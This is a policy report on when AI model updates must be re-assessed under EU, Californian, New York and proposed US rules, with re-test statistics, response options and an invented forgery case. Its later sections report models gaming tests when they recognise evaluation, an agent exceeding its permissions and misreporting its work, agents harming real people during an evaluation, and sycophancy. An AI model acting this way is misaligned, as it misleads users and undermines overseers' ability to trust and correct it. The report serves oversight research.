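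The third exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk identified. It must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on quick tests of both general and dangerous skills. There must also be no new way for the harm to happen and no known difference, such as in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The signatory may disregard minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. The reference generally has to have been through a full assessment, so that a series of small updates can't gradually raise the baseline. But the Code also accepts a reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, which may never have been assessed to that standard.

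Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points that they must describe and justify in their safety frameworks. The Code suggests basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. The test results help determine whether a full assessment is necessary, and any full assessment need not repeat earlier work that is still valid. In principle, this suits narrow gains well, because access to a new tool counts as a change in affordances.

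The Code covers fewer harms than its broad wording suggests. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code suggests considering sexual images made without consent. But a risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. Fake receipts probably would not meet that standard. A cloned voice might count as harmful manipulation if someone used it to deceive senior officials, as the person who impersonated Marco Rubio tried to do.

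### How OpenAI reads the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with both the Code and California's law. It follows the Code's rule on updates closely, but several small differences in wording make the duty lighter:

| Point | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of changes that call for an update | Post-training, new tools, more inference compute, new uses, incidents, better tests | Post-training, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, serious incidents |
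| Six-month duty | Send an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Lighter tests | Signatories "will" conduct them | OpenAI "may from time to time" conduct them |
| Deadline for a deliberate change | Before it reaches the market | None in the rule on updates |

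The third row matters most for narrow gains. If OpenAI connects a model to a code tool without changing the weights, the model's affordances change, so OpenAI couldn't use the Code's exception for an unchanged model. Under OpenAI's own wording, it could argue that the model's capabilities are the same. The tool might still count as an integration that materially increases risk, but someone at OpenAI would first have to reach that conclusion.

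The framework is a public summary of the one OpenAI maintains for the EU, which may be more precise. Even if the summary is looser, OpenAI is still bound by what it agreed to in the Code. OpenAI has also done more than the summary requires. When it launched dots, its always-on agents, it re-tested alignment and safeguards, although it reused the capability results from GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the Code required more than that. OpenAI could reasonably say that nothing material had changed because dots mostly combined existing features. A critic could reply that the framework itself treats capability results as only a lower bound. The AI Office can read the conditions OpenAI had listed in the Model Report, but the public can't, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

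### When someone else changes the model

The European Commission's guidelines use a different test for downstream modifiers, which are firms that change another company's model. A modifier becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

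The guidelines estimate the training compute of many language models as 6 × parameters × tokens of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A firm that fine-tuned it would reach the compute threshold only after about 6.7 trillion tokens of new data. Training it on a billion tokens of protein research would use 0.005% of the original compute, but it might still improve the skill whose weakness kept the model below a biological threshold.

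A firm that adds a tool, improves the scaffold, allows longer runs or loosens a filter uses no training compute, so it can't cross the compute threshold, however much more the model can then do. The firm may still have duties as the provider of an AI *system*, the finished product, but the duties for the model stay with the original developer. If that developer has signed the Code, it has to update its report when it becomes aware that outside products have materially changed how people use the model, though it may not learn of this for some time.

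The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer's changes. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large initial training run, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. So adding a code tool could require a new assessment if OpenAI does it, but create no new model duties for a customer who does the same.

Section 3.2 of the guidelines bases this rule on two sources. Recital 97 of the AI Act, an introductory passage, notes that people may modify or fine-tune models into new ones. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. The rule is easily confused with the Act's provisions on "substantial modification", which concern high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Recital 109 limits the modifier's duties to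 the modification itself, so the modifier doesn't have to document the whole model. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and assess the risks.

The European Commission devised the fraction, which isn't binding. The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion", so one could still argue that a smaller modification with serious effects should count. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it with less qualification, as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach it at present and says that it is mainly thinking of future ones.

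If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. Oddly, if training the original took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a firm that doesn't know this faces a limit 50 times lower than a firm that does.

Another part of the guidelines covers narrow gains much better. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can argue to the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The Commission strongly advises the provider to describe anything relevant to the model's abilities, including its inputs and outputs, the tools it is likely to use and its expected context length. If the Commission agrees, the provider is exempt from the extra duties, but it must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially. A model exempted partly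 because it had a short context window and no tools could therefore lose its exemption if it gained a longer window or access to tools.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office planned to treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, require a company to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

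A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, and this covers the model "throughout [its] entire lifecycle". Because the Commission counts later updates as part of the same model, a company could in principle add several new skills to an old model before the full duties apply. Otherwise, this broad definition makes the rules stricter, because a developer can't escape its continuing duties by calling an update a new product.

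Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it has not yet ruled on what "materially undermined" means. The Commission's investigation of Grok won't settle the question, because it concerns a different law, the Digital Services Act.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", the developer must publish a transparency report. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

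The law doesn't define "substantially modified" or specify whether the modification has to affect the weights, whether several small updates count together, or whether a change in the safeguards is enough. Large developers have to settle these questions themselves and describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Smaller developers also have to apply the term, but they don't have to publish such a description.

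OpenAI's framework is meant to satisfy this requirement but never uses the phrase. It has a rule on updating reports for models subject to the EU's AI Act and mentions that a new version may prompt lighter tests. An outsider can't tell from these passages whether a new code tool would lead to a new report in California, though OpenAI might argue that the passages, together with its Preparedness Framework, are enough.

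The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a large developer can face a civil penalty if it doesn't follow the framework it publishes. A company that promised a new report for every added tool would be easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promised a report "as appropriate". The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex partly because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific condition.

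Even with a clear definition, the law would require disclosure but not necessarily a new test. The report summarises whatever assessments the developer's own framework calls for. If the framework lets the developer reuse old results, the report to the State of California can summarise those.

The law is stricter than some company frameworks in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a gain in dangerous knowledge by arguing that a competitor's model already offers the same help. But the risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A million small frauds with cloned voices would not meet this threshold, because each would be a separate incident.

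New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act's wording is almost identical to California's, including the undefined term "substantially modified". The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they decide what qualifies, which may produce better explanations. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The act also has a section on rulemaking, so the state may be able to clarify "substantially modified" without a new law.

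The likely effect on the four skills is as follows, assuming that a large developer adds each one to a model it has already released:

| New skill | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text in images | Probably not for forged documents; possibly for accurate weapons diagrams | Probably not, since images were already an output |
| Voice cloning | Only if it adds to large-scale manipulation or the deception of senior decision-makers | Arguably, if speech is a new output that the published report doesn't list |
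| Code execution | Yes, if the case for release relied on the model not being able to run programs | Depends on the developer's own definition |
| Longer context | Yes, if it materially weakens refusals or makes long attacks feasible | Depends on the developer's own definition |

The one-third guideline wouldn't cover any of them, because it doesn't apply to the developer's own changes, and an outside firm could normally add any of them with far less training.

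### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on when deployed models must be reassessed. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four others, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require model cards, independent audits and "ongoing assessments", with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). "Ongoing" could mean on a schedule, in response to changes, or both, and only doing both would deal well with narrow gains.

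Trahan has since revised the bill. By early December there were two other major proposals, according to Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Approval before release protects the public from a later gain only if the law treats a significant upgrade as a new release. Evaluators inside a company would depend less on how the law defines a release, because they could see a change log before customers got the change. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January will lapse.

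### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later.

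The manufacturer includes the plan in its application to sell the device. The plan's first part describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests, the score the new version must reach and how users will learn of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

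For example, a program might look for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan could allow retraining for a new brand of scanner if the retrained program finds at least 95% of strokes in 500 scans from that brand and does no worse than before on scans from the old scanners. (The figures are invented.) A version that also looked for tumours would need a new application, because the plan doesn't cover it.

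The statute also guards against gradual drift. A manufacturer can get some devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one updated under the plan. Comparing each update of an AI model with the last fully assessed version follows the same principle.

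Much of this would work for a general-purpose model. Developers often know months ahead that they will add a tool or lengthen the context window. A developer planning to go from 200,000 tokens to a million could commit in advance to testing the model's refusals and its ability to carry out long cyberattacks at the new length. It could also set which results would lead it to release the change, hold it back or begin a full assessment. It would have to choose those thresholds before the feature was finished and had a launch date.

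The EU Code already requires part of such a plan. In the Model Report, signatories must describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of future versions may differ. They don't have to specify a test and a passing score for each planned change. Adding these would take little extra work, and the AI Office could object to a weak test before the developer relied on it.

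Other features of medical devices are harder to reproduce for AI models. A stroke program has one intended use, and doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a stroke. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and nobody can check its answers against a record of every harm it might enable. Further post-training may improve skills not listed in the plan, as when GPT-4o learned to imitate its users' voices. The plan also covers only the developer's changes, but outsiders build scaffolds and adapt their methods to get around the safeguards.

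The FDA can also refuse to authorise a device. The EU Code and the two state laws require companies to report to regulators or the public, but none requires a company to get approval before releasing an update. A plan that needs no approval is more like a company's own framework, although a published plan would still be easier to enforce than the wording "as appropriate".

### Flexible wording or a number

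The argument for a numerical threshold is that everyone can apply it in the same way. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator with the same figures should reach the same answer. A number also makes it harder for a company to reinterpret its rule after seeing the results. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that is fairly easy to estimate, though the Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

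Numerical thresholds go out of date, however. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Compute figures are also imprecise. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a firm that reports using 30% of the original model's compute may have used 39%, which is over the limit. Giving a model a new tool also would not trigger any compute threshold. It could trigger a threshold based on test scores, but someone would have to replace the test within about a year, which is faster than legislators usually work.

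Flexible wording covers tools, inference compute and changes nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is that the company applies it first, often just before a launch it would rather not delay. Two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. A regulator can overrule them only if it learns of the change and has the staff to examine it. The experts who drafted the Code thought the AI Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people.

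The flexible rule is clearly better for narrow gains because the one-third rule misses nearly all of them. Adding a short list of component changes that always require a quick test would give "substantially modified" a minimum meaning in California and New York. Numerical thresholds would still be useful for deciding which companies the law covers.

The AI Office could make its own rule more precise without changing the Code by insisting that signatories list conditions that can be checked. For example, the company and the AI Office could both check whether a model "completes more than three of our ten long attack scenarios, with any tool that customers can use", whereas they would have to argue later about what counts as "a significant increase in cyber capability".

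## Running the re-test and acting on the result

When a capability gain triggers a re-test, someone has to decide what to test, how thoroughly, and what to do about the result. It is best to settle most of this before testing starts, because by the time results come in, the new feature often has a launch date and the people who built it have a strong interest in what counts as a pass.

### Fixing the scope

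A re-test starts with the entry in the risk-assumption register that the change may have made false. The other entries get only a quick automated check.

The scope should fit on a page. It should state the exact version, tools and settings that customers will get, the baseline version, the step of the harm pathway under test, and the smallest change that would matter. That smallest change is easy to misjudge because it depends on the rest of the pathway. The invoice fraud from earlier has four other steps that each work 90% of the time. If the invoice step improves from 5% to 15%, the success rate of the whole fraud triples, from 3.3% to 9.8%. But if the forger can fall back on a word processor that works 80% of the time, the same improvement raises the fraud's success rate only from 53% to 54%.

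### How deep to go

Most re-tests fit one of three levels:

| Level | What testers do | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | Run the same scored tasks on the new version and the baseline | Hours to days |
| Targeted expert test | Have specialists or trial participants attempt one pathway with the complete product | Days to a couple of weeks |
| Full assessment | Test every severe harm and every safeguard, bring in outsiders, and rewrite the case for release | Weeks |

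A case moves up a level when the simpler test produces a worrying result that repeats on fresh tasks, or when that test can't measure the risk. A feature that might coach novices in laboratory work should therefore go straight to experts. Other reasons to move up are a baseline already close to a threshold, a change that affects several pathways, and a release the developer can't undo.

Sometimes only the safeguards need testing. If the developer already accepts that its model can do the harmful thing, a higher capability score won't change the decision. This is true of GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has given it the top rating. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but it would be weak protection on its own. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of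 working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and it monitors those accounts across conversations. It also does regression testing by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This catches old weaknesses that have come back, but finding new ones requires new attacks.

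Accepting one level of ability doesn't cover the next, so a gain in protein design would still call for a capability test of Astra.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the baseline version succeeds at a harmful step in 5% of trials, and the developer wants to know whether the new version has reached 15%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't real (the two-sided error rate) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials per version is roughly

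n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen error rate and power. This gives 137, and a slightly more careful formula gives about 140. With 50 trials per version, the developer would miss the rise about six times in ten. Smaller rises need far more trials. Detecting a move from 5% to 10% takes about 435 per version, while 35 are enough for a move from 5% to 30%.

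These figures assume that every trial is independent, but ten attempts at one task give less information than single attempts at ten tasks. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, then 140 runs spread over 14 tasks give about as much information as 38 independent ones. Giving both versions the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision.

A safeguard test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a filter lets through 3% of harmful requests, a tester who sends 100 still has about a 5% chance of seeing none get through. In general, the highest plausible rate after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. The difference between 3% and 0.1% matters because attackers can try repeatedly.

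Running many checks creates the opposite problem. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% error rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). About half of those alarms would be apparent drops rather than rises. A developer can make each check stricter, but then it misses more real changes unless it also pays for more trials:

| Error rate per check | Chance of a false alarm in ten checks | Chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% with 140 trials per version |
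|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 94% |
| 5% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 49% |

The choice of row in this table depends on how serious the harm would be. A false alarm takes up some days of expert time, while a miss can let the harm happen, so it makes sense to tolerate more false alarms for biological weapons than for fake receipts. Repeating a positive check on fresh tasks is still an easy compromise, but if each check has 80% power, both will detect a real rise only 64% of the time. For the worst harms, one positive result is probably enough to justify the next level of testing.

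Trials with people rarely reach these numbers, because no developer will put 140 novices through a laboratory course for each update. The developer can either look only for large effects or treat an unclear result as a positive one. OpenAI took the second approach in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

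### Tests that miss what they are looking for

More trials don't help if the test is flawed. The most familiar flaw is weak elicitation, which testers can check for by running the test on a model known to have the skill, or by training a copy of the new model on similar tasks. If the score hardly moves, the test would probably not have detected the skill in the new version either.

A developer can also easily test the model without its new tool by mistake, because a test setup left over from the previous version won't include it. The scores then match the baseline, and they conclude that nothing has changed.

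Connecting real tools carries risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match what an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added monitoring during the runs and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September. Each control may make the test a little less like the product, so testers need to record which tools they restricted. A simulated copy of a website is often a reasonable substitute for the real one.

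For a new medium, a tester first needs to check that the filter receives the input at all. The tester can send the same hundred requests as text, speech and photographs, and compare the block rates. The filter's logs should show whether it classified a photograph as harmless or never received it. That determines whether the developer needs to train the filter further or connect it to the image input.

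### Models that recognise a test

A newer difficulty is that models often notice they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such results as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI agents.

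A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently 96% of the time. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read a model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic's system card offers little to no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

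A model may behave worse in a re-test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Giving it the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from giving it an incorrect one. A model that thinks a test is about persistence may push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

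*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a single sentence to say that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work. It may also fit with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added sentence hints at what the test is measuring.

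The upgrade from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 cut cheating by 23 percentage points without the extra line and by 46 points with it. A developer whose re-test looks like a test could therefore credit a new version with twice the improvement it has made.

Counting how often models mention being tested doesn't solve this. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized the test less often, or recognized it just as often but mentioned it less.

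A better remedy is to make the test resemble ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and has the new version respond in place of the old one. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools. Outsiders don't have those private conversations, so OpenAI tested a public substitute, a collection called WildChat. The company took about 100,000 conversations from it, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with its best estimates for real use. AISI has built a tool for simulating realistic deployment on top of Petri, an open-source program for testing alignment.

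Replaying old conversations is good at showing whether existing uses have got worse, but it doesn't cover a new skill, such as using a new tool, because nobody used it in those conversations. The developer still has to write tests for the new use, or introduce it to a few people and watch what happens.

### An update withdrawn for flattery

An update can also do harm without adding any skill. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is more serious when someone wants advice about their health or marriage.

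OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

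The update generally scored well on OpenAI's prepared tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

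The A/B test was a poor check on this update. The new training signal rewarded answers that users liked, and the test measured the same thing, so flattery does well on both. A measure that the developer has just trained on can't provide independent evidence that the training went well.

OpenAI watched the reaction for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

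None of the four screening questions would have caught this update, since it didn't remove a bottleneck, evade a filter, lower an attacker's costs or complete a pathway. A re-test after further training therefore needs some tests of conduct as well as skill. A simple test for flattery is to show the model the same bad business plan from an enthusiastic user and from a doubtful one, and see whether its verdict changes.

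### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people had expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

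*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal as reporting that the model had become worse in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed the decision in a statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). Jain said the new model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its task and having it persist when it meets "friction".

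That trade-off explains why a benchmark could have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like a clear improvement. An agent that gives up less easily finishes more tasks, but some of the obstacles it gets past are bugs and others are permissions the user hasn't given. A score that counts finished tasks goes up in both cases. OpenAI compared the model's conduct with that of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse.

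Jain's statement gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the regressions were. If Hsu and Arnesen's finding applies here, the model might have behaved better in real use than in the tests, but a developer would be unwise to count on that. Cancelling was relatively easy because OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. It would have been much harder for a company with nothing else to offer, or with a rival's launch a week away. The decision is still good evidence that a developer can treat a model's conduct as a reason not to launch it, as OpenAI had promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

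### Choosing a response

Developers have several responses available, and they differ most in how quickly they work and how easy they are to undo:

| Response | Speed | Ease of undoing it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Very easy | Leaves the cause in place |
| Limit on the feature or its users | Minutes to hours, if a switch exists | Very easy | Another surface may still offer the feature |
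| Stronger filter | Days to weeks, with testing | Easy | Blocks some honest users, and attackers adapt |
| Return to the previous version | About a day for GPT-4o | Fairly easy | Brings back faults that the update had fixed |
| Staged release | Has to be in place at launch | Easy at each stage | Early users may not include any attackers |
| Cancellation | Immediate, before launch | Easy, since the developer can release later | Users lose the improvements too |

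Fast and slow responses work best together. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on Sunday night because fully reverting to the old version would take longer. A developer can likewise switch off a suspect tool first, then spend two weeks finding out whether that was necessary. If the alarm was false, some customers will have lost a feature for those two weeks, but waiting for the full results before acting would leave the tool running throughout.

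Staged release limits how many people a missed problem can reach. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and programmers. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. A few days is enough to notice crashes and crude misuse, but probably not to notice a patient attacker.

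Staged release matters even inside the company. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use its Claude Mythos Preview model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use. The review was too short to recreate long jobs on a live network. The institute concludes that control should depend less on tests before deployment and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That seems right for agents that run for days, provided someone has the authority to stop them at each stage.

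All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove its filters and train it further, and the developer can't recall it. The developer can publish a safer successor, but the people who most want the dangerous version have no reason to switch. An open-weight release therefore calls for a full assessment where a hosted model might get only a targeted test. Offering the model through an API for some months first also helps, because the developer can still withdraw it during that time.

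Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo harm that has already happened, either, as the Grok case showed. When a mistake would harm someone permanently, the developer has more reason to test before launch, even if the model would be easy to withdraw.

### An invented case, from change log to decision

The company, product and figures in this example are invented. A company sells an office assistant to small businesses. On a Monday, its deployment software logs that the assistant can now edit photographs that users upload, and that the feature has reached 2% of customers. The register lists the assumption that fewer than one in ten of the assistant's forged invoices would fool an accounts clerk. The head of image products, who is responsible for that entry, switches the feature off while the tests run.

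The company writes down its rule before testing. If clerks accept more than one in ten forgeries of any kind, the feature stays off until there is good evidence that the filters let through fewer than 5% of forgery requests.

On Tuesday, the automated checks show a rise in the document score and an unexpected rise in the score for long cyberattacks. On fresh tasks, the cyberattack score returns to normal, so the team treats its rise as a false alarm. The document score is still high, so the case moves up to a targeted test.

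On Thursday, 14 accounts clerks each sort 100 invoices at their usual speed. Seventy are genuine and thirty are forged, ten by each of three methods:

| How the assistant made the forgery | Accepted by clerks |
|---|---|
| Baseline version, from scratch | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| New version, from scratch | 11 of 140 (8%) |
| New version, by editing a photo of a real invoice | 49 of 140 (35%) |

Chance could easily explain the difference between 7 and 11, but not the 49. If the testers had left out the editing feature, they would have found no clear change. The real figure is probably above 35%, because clerks who know they are in a test look more carefully.

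The team also checks the filter. It blocks 92 in 100 requests when users type out an invoice and ask for a copy with new bank details, but 15 in 100 when they upload a photograph and type only "use these details instead". The filter's records show that it never processed the photographs.

Someone on the product team objects that anyone can forge an invoice in ordinary editing software. The testers ask a designer to try. The designer's forgeries are about as convincing as the assistant's, but each takes 40 minutes, while the assistant needs less than one. The company decides that the time saved is large enough to matter and keeps the feature off.

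The team spends two weeks connecting the filter to uploaded pictures and training it on them. They then send it 300 new forgery requests, and six (2%) get through. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 4%, so the result meets the company's rule. The filter also blocks 9 of 300 honest requests, such as correcting a typing error on the customer's own invoice. The company accepts this error rate and adds a way to appeal.

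It restores the feature to 2% of customers, then 20%, then everyone over the following three weeks, while the abuse team watches for complaints about fake invoices. In the register, it replaces the assumption that the assistant forges badly with the assumption that the filter stops at least 95% of requests to forge payment documents. The head of safeguards now owns the new row. Any change to the filter will reopen it, even one an engineer makes only to reduce appeals.
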